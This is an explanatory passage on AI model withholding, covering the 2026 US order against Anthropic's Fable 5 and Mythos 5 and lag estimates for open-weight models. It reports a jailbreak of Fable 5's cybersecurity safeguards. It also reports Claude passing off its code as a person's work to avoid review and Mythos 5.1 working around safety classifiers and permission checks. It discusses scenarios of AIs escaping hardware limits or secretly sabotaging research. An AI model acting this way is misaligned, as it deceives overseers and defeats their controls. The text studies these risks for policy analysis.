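Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both models far more severely than Anthropic had. On the evening of June 12, the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no details of the national security concern. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real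 time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

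Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost no risk, because it gave people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the unprotected model too dangerous for the public, so if people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 might be that dangerous too.

The disagreement depends on how much a particular bypass unlocks. The Amazon technique seems to have unlocked very little. A "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities at once, would be far more serious. Nobody was known to have found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. Anthropic's tests therefore support restoring access after this bypass, but they don't show how long the safeguards will hold.

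The legal basis was also new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also consistently held that using software remotely over the internet was not an export, but the letter treated such use as an export that required a licence. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

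Access returned in stages. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce". While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to its future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

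The stated concern was hacking, not self-improvement. But unlike Anthropic's own classifiers, the order applied to some of the developer's own staff, covering foreign employees but not Americans.

### Later models and other developers

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement but relaxed parts of it. By August, the biology classifiers were sending blocked requests to a newer model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do in June.

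Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents a single model with two levels of access. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. The opening summaries of the two later announcements mention safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI development, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies its June restriction on requests about frontier training.

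OpenAI restricted its Astra model in a similar way. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and it introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 it announced that a broad release would come soon, with the strongest hacking capabilities limited to trusted testers at first, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. These limits apply to hacking and do not restrict the use of Astra to build better AI.

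### People the limits do not reach

If a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a customer, the customer can switch to another model. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique showed that a block can make little difference when other models have the same ability. Those tests covered only a few hacking tasks, though, and a lab that wants help with frontier training may find the alternatives noticeably worse.

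Restricting what users can get from a model also doesn't limit the developer's own use of it. Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), disclosed that staff were using Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data. They were using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, in similar ways, and it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and described it as one of many experimental versions that it trains in the normal course of research.

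By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and their claims about particular models are hard to check, but neither company dismissed the concern in its reply, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

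An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic's records contain evidence that internal models can pose risks. The June system card lists a case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company later caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursue a separate goal. Mills also attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

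Keeping a model internal makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but the people best placed to use it to build a successor still have access. They have more computing power and fewer restrictions than almost any customer.

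## The argument that withholding cannot contain the risk

Critics of withholding base an argument on the people whom a company's limits do not reach. The argument has four premises:

1. Access: people outside the restriction can get what they need to build a self-improving system.
2. Timing: they get it before the restriction has served its purpose.
3. Unconstrained use: at least one of them runs the system without constraints.
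4. Sufficiency: one such system is enough to cause the catastrophe.

The conclusion is that withholding does not contain the risk.

### What follows from the premises

If all four premises are true, the catastrophe happens while the danger lasts, so F(t) rises above the tolerated level, ε, and containment fails. The timing premise depends on what the restriction is for. Usually a restriction is meant to hold until something else makes the danger manageable, such as stronger defences or a reliable way of controlling very capable AI. In that case, the premise is true if outsiders get the capability before that protection is ready. If the protection never arrives, the premise is true no matter when outsiders get the capability.

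The argument doesn't require certainty about its four premises. Multiplying the probability of the access premise by the probability of each later premise, given the ones before it, gives a minimum for the chance of catastrophe, because the developer's own system could also cause one. If each of these probabilities is 70%, the minimum is 24%, and if each is only 32%, it is still just over 1%. So a society that tolerates a risk of at most 1% can think each premise more likely false than true and still find that withholding doesn't contain the danger. Someone who defends withholding as containment has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely, or that several are fairly unlikely.

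A restriction that fails to contain a catastrophe may still delay it or make it less likely. To conclude that withholding is useless, a critic must also argue that delaying or reducing the risk isn't worth the restriction's drawbacks. The argument also doesn't imply that the leading developer should publish everything, since publication could give more people the capability sooner. And because the argument concerns outsiders, it is not a reason to remove the sandboxes that protect a developer from its own agents.

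A company that shows its restriction slowed a rival down has shown that the restriction had some effect, but not that withholding can contain the risk.

### From GPT-2 to Fable 5

People made parts of this argument before anyone had a working self-improving system of the kind described earlier. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, and declined to publish the largest versions. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news articles. Lawfare recounted that OpenAI first published a small version with 117 million weights. In May it published one with 345 million and offered two larger versions, of up to 1.5 billion, to partners working on countermeasures. OpenAI called this "staged release".

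*When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?* (Mak, 2019), an article in Slate, covered the debate in its first days. Some observers welcomed OpenAI's caution, while others accused it of scaremongering or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", which is the access premise. Huyen still thought the policy might be valuable as a precedent for later projects.

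OpenAI compared its policy to "responsible disclosure", in which a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet while the vendor fixes it, and then publishes. The digital rights group EFF objected that fake text has no vendor who could fix it, and that OpenAI had set no date for a final release. On this view, there was no point at which the restriction would have served its purpose. EFF wanted the public to know more, so that people could learn to detect such text or live with its consequences.

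OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that November, after outsiders had replicated it. The critics were therefore right that withholding the model would not prevent access. But nobody's argument depended on the sufficiency premise, that one reckless user with one copy could cause a catastrophe. This was not true of GPT-2, and the worry was that many users would produce a flood of fake text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the complete argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He argues that because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. If every powerful developer held back, this "just delays this time limit", unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.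 Deliberately weak systems have the same problem, since a sponge is perfectly safe but building one does not stop a rival from building something dangerous six months later. The two years and the five rivals are illustrations, not measurements. Yudkowsky concludes that people have to solve the problem of controlling AI before a deadline, not that delay is worthless.

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 revived the argument in June 2026. The security expert Bruce Schneier responded with an essay in The Guardian, republished on Schneier on Security as *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). He thought the problem was the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. For example, a company in Prague had reproduced the few hacking abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify, using a smaller and cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness. Harnesses don't need vast data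 or data centres, so withholding a model doesn't prevent this approach, and a ban could at best delay the problem briefly.

Schneier adds that the delay might be useful if people used it to decide together what to do, but sees no institution through which they could. The essay's conclusion that the order "won't help" therefore depends on a political judgement as well as a technical one. A reader more hopeful about international coordination could accept Schneier's whole account of diffusion and still favour a ban.

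SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter to the government in which more than 100 security leaders went further. The signatories called models of the Mythos class "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. They concluded that the order did harm, because defenders need the best tools to fix flaws before attackers find them. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements contradict each other. They are certainly in tension, since defenders lose less by doing without a model if it isn't special. The signatories could answer that only defenders follow the rules, so even a small loss falls entirely on them.

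*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) treats the end of the controls after nearly three weeks as a sign that they were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards, which gave the government another reason to lift the controls. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) draws on a longer record, observing that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

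An outsider who can match Mythos at finding software flaws may still lack the computing power to train a better model, so the access premise could hold for hacking but not for self-improvement.

### Three invented cases

How well the argument works depends on what self-improvement turns out to require. The table applies the premises to three invented situations.

| Premise | A method that needs a data centre only one firm has | A published method that runs on eight chips | Ten capable firms, of which nine comply |
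|---|---|---|---|
| Access | False until others match the hardware or steal the finished model | True | True |
| Timing | Depends on how fast the hardware gap closes | True unless defences are already in place | True unless defences are already in place |
| Unconstrained use | Uncertain, because few others could ever run it | Almost certain | True if the remaining firm is reckless |
| Sufficiency | Plausible, because the system is very large | Doubtful | Depends on whether the nine can stop the other firm |

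Suppose the data centre has a million chips and the nearest rival has 125,000. If better methods halve the number of chips required each year, the rival can run the method after three years, or after 18 months if it also doubles its own stock each year. Until then the access premise is false even if the leading firm publishes the method, so keeping the method secret adds little at first. Keeping the finished model secret matters much more. Running a model takes far fewer chips than creating it, so a thief who took the weights would not need the data centre.

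No company can withhold a published method that needs only eight chips, which fit in a single server, and somebody will almost certainly misuse it. If 10,000 groups try it, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running it without constraints, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99%. The premise still in doubt is that eight chips are enough for dangerous self-improvement. A system confined to them has little computing power, and its gains may level off early. The leading labs could also run the same method on far more hardware. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a system escapes its hardware limit by getting onto the internet without permission and building something smarter than itself on machines it can hack.

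The less hardware a method needs, the more people can use it, but the less obvious it is that any one of them could cause a catastrophe with it. The argument is most worrying for methods in between, which a careless developer could afford and which are still powerful enough for that carelessness to be disastrous.

If nine of ten capable firms withhold tool access, there are fewer uncontrolled systems, and this reduces the harm if harm grows with their number. But if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause the harm, the nine firms' restraint does not contain the risk.

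The firm that goes ahead may have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose optimism is mistaken.

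Suppose that running the system would be a mistake, and that each of the ten firms independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. For that to fall to 1%, each firm's chance of error would have to be about 0.1%. Real firms read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. This makes it less likely that any firm goes ahead, but more likely that all of them do. Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position defer to the group, which helps only if every firm accepts the principle or the others can enforce it.

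### When the leader pulls away

A company that improves its own AI might get so far ahead that its rivals never matter. Tom Davidson, who studies this at the non-profit Forethought, explains how in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company that automated their work could run thousands or millions of AI researchers in parallel. The first company to do this would speed up while its rivals still depended on people.

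If self-improvement speeds up progress, even a constant lag would mean a widening gap in capability. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as a follower that is always six months behind. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lag makes the leader eight times as capable.

But a wide gap doesn't make any of the premises false. The follower still reaches the leader's current level six months later. If that level is enough for a catastrophe, the leader's further progress helps only if the leader uses it to protect everyone else. Yudkowsky calls a decisive step of this kind a "pivotal act", and argues that any AI able to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems would itself be dangerous. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for a political route instead, on the grounds that a healthy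 lead for the United States and its allies would leave a margin for error, and that American leadership is the only realistic path to a nonproliferation regime. Either way, the leader must be able to control its own system, and restrictions on outsiders do nothing to ensure that.

It isn't clear that leads grow. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Anthropic pulled clearly ahead with Mythos and Fable 5, by a surprising margin. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, also from mid-2026, found that the race looked more even. Anthropic had been especially strong in coding agents, the tool most likely to make a lead compound, but OpenAI had always stayed close behind. The two assessments partly concern different models, because Second Thoughts compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, a less capable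 Anthropic model than Mythos. Limited computing power may also hold a leader back, since AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson considers this the strongest objection to a runaway explosion in software.

Another reply would apply even if the leader's AI were improving very quickly. Suppose the leader builds three models in a row, each with help from the one before, and then sells access to the third. A fast follower can use the third model to help build a fourth, without having paid to develop the first two. The leader's self-improvement has also raised the follower's starting point, and the follower might even overtake the leader at a fraction of the cost.

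How well this works depends on what the leader sells. It can keep its best models for its own staff and sell weaker or narrower ones, limit how much outsiders can use them, or refuse research requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In 2025, most of the researchers Transformer interviewed thought the labs' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because companies needed to impress investors. Davidson expected secrecy to become more attractive once AI did most of the research. In November 2026, insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI described far stronger unreleased models, which suggests that this may already be happening.

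A follower also needs its own chips, because access to a good research assistant does not provide the computing power to train its successor. The fast-follower reply is therefore strong when the leader sells its best model to well-equipped rivals, but weak when it sells little. To protect its lead, the leader would have to withhold more, keep doing so, and prevent theft of the weights. If it succeeded, everyone else's safety would depend on how one company used a system that outsiders could not examine.

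### Weak followers and strong defences

Another objection is that by the time a careless outsider has a self-improving system, defenders may have better ones, and the outsider's system may be too weak to do much harm.

Anthropic's plan for Mythos relied on a similar argument. *The Day After Mythos* describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to harden critical internet infrastructure against hacking capabilities that Anthropic expected open models to have soon. Mozilla, Apple, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies that received the preview version. The plan assumed that others would gain these capabilities and aimed to have defenders repair their software first. If they do, the restriction has served its purpose, and later systems with the same capabilities will find fewer flaws to exploit.

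This is the best case for withholding as part of a containment strategy, but it works only for dangers that defenders can fix in advance. A software company can write a patch and its customers can install it, but as EFF noted in 2019, nobody can patch a society's vulnerability to convincing fake text. The same is true of its vulnerability to new diseases. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns more generally that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, and offers a framework for comparing fields by how much their knowledge helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

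Withholding can also keep the tools from the people who are supposed to build defences. Korman pointed out that Glasswing, which had about 200 members, left most defenders without access to Mythos's abilities. A researcher quoted by MIT Technology Review made a similar point about GPT-2, saying that models like it are the best available tools for identifying the fake text they produce.

The weakness of a follower's system may also be temporary. Unlike an ordinary program, a self-improving one that is too weak to cause a catastrophe may become strong enough without anybody replacing it. Defenders would have to stay ahead of every such system for as long as it kept improving, and the objection gives no reason to expect they always would.

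### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions the argument's assumption that a capable AI free of constraints would improve itself. The usual reason for assuming this is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that an improved AI would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons that a very capable AI would threaten people.

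An AI trained to make paper clips may come to value bending metal for its own sake, because the training rewards anything that leads to more clips. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have observed it in simple systems. One AI earned rewards for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

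The paper-clip AI could train a more capable successor on the same reward. But the successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient than bending them, and come to value casting. It would then compete with the original AI for metal, and would probably win. The original AI can't easily prevent this by copying its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody knows how to read. It therefore has good reason to wait until it can align a successor with its own goals.

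Whether an AI would wait depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities. Salib works through all six possible orders, which reduce to four patterns.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk, improving itself, aligning a successor | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognising the risk, aligning a successor, improving itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
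| Improving itself, recognising the risk, aligning a successor | Improves itself for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Any order in which aligning a successor comes before recognising the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can and never pauses | High |

Salib considers the order in the top row by far the most likely because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand the risk from powerful AI, only a few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. The most dangerous orders would be likely only if alignment were surprisingly easy, in which case people could probably solve it too. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, at least if AIs can influence it. AIs might also restrain one another more successfully than people do, for instance by showing each other their code.

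Salib's argument covers only AIs that choose for themselves whether to improve. If it is right, such a system would hold back even if a reckless outsider removed every constraint. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past the human level themselves, and could also do it using narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals, which the paper calls a serious danger. Current systems are closer to this description. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its code because its developers built a loop that makes it do so, and Claude carries out research that Anthropic's staff assign. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 does not look like a plateau, but it isn't a fair test of Salib's prediction because people were directing the work.

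An AI would also have less to fear from some kinds of self-improvement than from others. Rewriting the harness doesn't change the weights, which hold the AI's goals. Salib finds that copying and faster hardware could still produce conflicts. But a better editing tool or a better memory seems much less threatening to an AI than a retrained successor.

Even if most AIs held back, one that did not might be enough to cause the catastrophe. Salib hopes that the first few self-improving AIs would coordinate, but accepts that coordination could break down as people built more of them. He suggests that AIs might prevent this by sabotaging human research, for example by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. That could stop a more dangerous system from appearing, but AIs that secretly sabotaged their developers' work would already be out of the developers' control.

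### What evidence would decide the premises

All four premises are empirical, though some are much easier to test than others. Access depends on how much computing power, data and skill a self-improving system needs, who already has them, and how quickly the requirements fall. If an outside group reproduced a leading lab's self-improvement results with parts anyone can obtain, that would settle the question for that method.

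Whether the premise about timing holds depends on both how long others take to match a withheld capability and how long defenders need to prepare for it. A nine-month lag is long if preparation takes six months, but short if it takes five years.

Evidence about unconstrained use comes from the number of capable developers and what they have done with earlier systems, including whether they removed safeguards or broke agreements. One well-documented case would prove that somebody is willing to run such a system without limits. A clean record would be reassuring, but it could not show that the next developer will be as careful.

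Sufficiency is the hardest to test because nobody can run the experiment. Indirect evidence could come from observing whether small self-improving systems' gains level off, and from contests between attackers with weaker models and defenders with stronger ones. Tests of whether an agent can acquire more computing power on its own would also help.

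## How quickly others catch up with a withheld model

Testing the timing premise requires an estimate of how long outsiders take to match a withheld capability. Researchers estimate this mainly by tracking open-weight models and measuring the lag between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a model others can obtain.

### Counting the days

To calculate a lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to the Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4, 2026. The first closed model to score at least that high,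 Claude Fable 5.1, had been released 64 days earlier.

After that, no better open-weight model appeared, so the lag grew by a day each day and reached 93 days by December 3. The best closed model was then Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore two or three months behind, depending on the date. The lag also depends on which countries' models are counted. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had matched 177 days earlier.

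A company deciding whether to withhold a model wants to know how long its lead will last, which is a slightly different question. Raschka's figures show that Fable 5's lead over open-weight models on this index lasted five months at most. Fable 5 was the first model to reach 323 but did not reach 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's launch. The length of Fable 5.2's lead is still unknown because no open-weight model has matched it. The measured lags cover only gaps that have closed, and a gap that is still open could last longer than any of them.

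### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it used the index to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

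In May 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated both models' scores, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model can pass it while probably still being weaker. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

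They also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Converting points to months requires an assumption about how fast the best closed models improve. Eight points in four months implies 24 points a year. At 15 points a year, the same gap would be:

8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

Epoch AI's data support the slower pace. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released a year later, scored 159.4. At that rate, about 12 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take eight months. The four-month estimate therefore depends heavily on the generous rule. Six months is a better estimate of how long open-weight models take to really equal a closed one.

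The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure by another method. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months.

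Hacking has had the most attention, because defenders want to know how long they have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, highlighted the change from 2025, when AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

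AISI warned that the shorter lag might not last, because the two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were still very new. A later estimate is consistent with that warning. The research index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 16, 2026, that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened.

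| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, averaged since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
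| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 3 months |

These lags are shorter than those of a few years ago. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate, also from Epoch AI, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Comparisons over such a long period are rough, because models become too capable for older tests to measure well. SemiAnalysis, a research company, therefore used different benchmarks for each generation and set each generation's best result to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was about seven months older.

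The lag is longer for people with little hardware. Few individuals can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the models they can run are weaker. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on an Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year.

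A model that lags behind a withheld one can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them in an update. A closed model could have done the same months earlier, but that makes little difference to someone whose browser is vulnerable.

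### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI suspects open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

GLM-5.2 shows how large the difference can be. CAISI tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a public version of the bug-fixing test described earlier, and on PortBench, CAISI's own private test, which asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

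| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on PortBench, the private one. Z.ai, its developer, had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench may be harder, which would spread the scores out, but that alone would not explain why GLM-5.2 ranked lower.

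Some private tests exaggerate the gap. Testers often try to keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. This doesn't explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores.

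The other reason is that developers don't release everything they have. Epoch AI and Raschka can count only models that outsiders could test, and both note that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that, outsiders are seven months behind the lab but only four behind its customers. In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones, so the delay between internal use and release may be growing.

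These estimates could also overstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks its tests slightly underestimate them. The choice of index also matters. Willison (2026) reported a different Artificial Analysis score, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro got 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. By that measure, Kimi had almost caught up before Moonshot published its weights.

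### Long research and engineering tasks

A general index is a poor guide to self-improvement because it mixes programming with subjects such as science and mathematics. A model could gain points without becoming much better at building AI. The closest public measure is the time horizon, explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR determines how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

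Measured by time horizon, the lag was long in late 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released that November, had a time horizon of a little under an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, had about the same horizon. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

More recent evidence is scarce. METR added no other open-weight model to its list between that November and May 2026. When it added an early figure for Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So even if METR tested the latest open-weight models, it might not be able to measure exactly how far they were behind the best closed models.

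Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted its own trend lines to METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that time horizons double every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, this lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. That is possible, but there are so few recent measurements of open models that their faster trend could easily be an artifact of the fit.

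The other long tests point to a lag of more than four months. GLM-5.2 was further behind in AISI's simulated network attack than in its narrow tasks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than narrow tasks. PortBench also involves substantial engineering. A lag of six to nine months from the closed model's public release is therefore a reasonable guess for the skills most relevant to building AI.

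Whether the timing premise is true therefore depends on how long a restriction has to last. A three-month restriction that gives software makers time to repair their products will probably end before an open-weight model catches up. If the restriction has to last until researchers can reliably control very capable AI, which could take years, open-weight models will almost certainly match the withheld model first.

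### How a withheld capability reaches others

A lag measures how long others took to catch up, but not how they did it. The method matters because a restriction on users works only on people who need something from the developer.

One way others catch up is by developing their own models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 17, 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that it had 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot described its performance as approaching that of Anthropic's Fable. The unveiling came a month after the US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A company could hardly train a model of that size in a month, so Moonshot must have started well before the order. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

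Interconnects' *Kimi K3* contrasts Moonshot's model with DeepSeek-R1, which came from a Chinese lab that moved unusually fast to a new kind of model. Moonshot got close to the leaders by scaling up what developers already understood, such as data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Its researchers had also developed a new way of passing information between a model's layers, which in their experiments matched the standard design with 20% less computing power for training.

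Restricting users cannot stop a company from doing this kind of work. At most, it can deny the company a better research assistant, as Anthropic's classifiers for AI development are meant to do.

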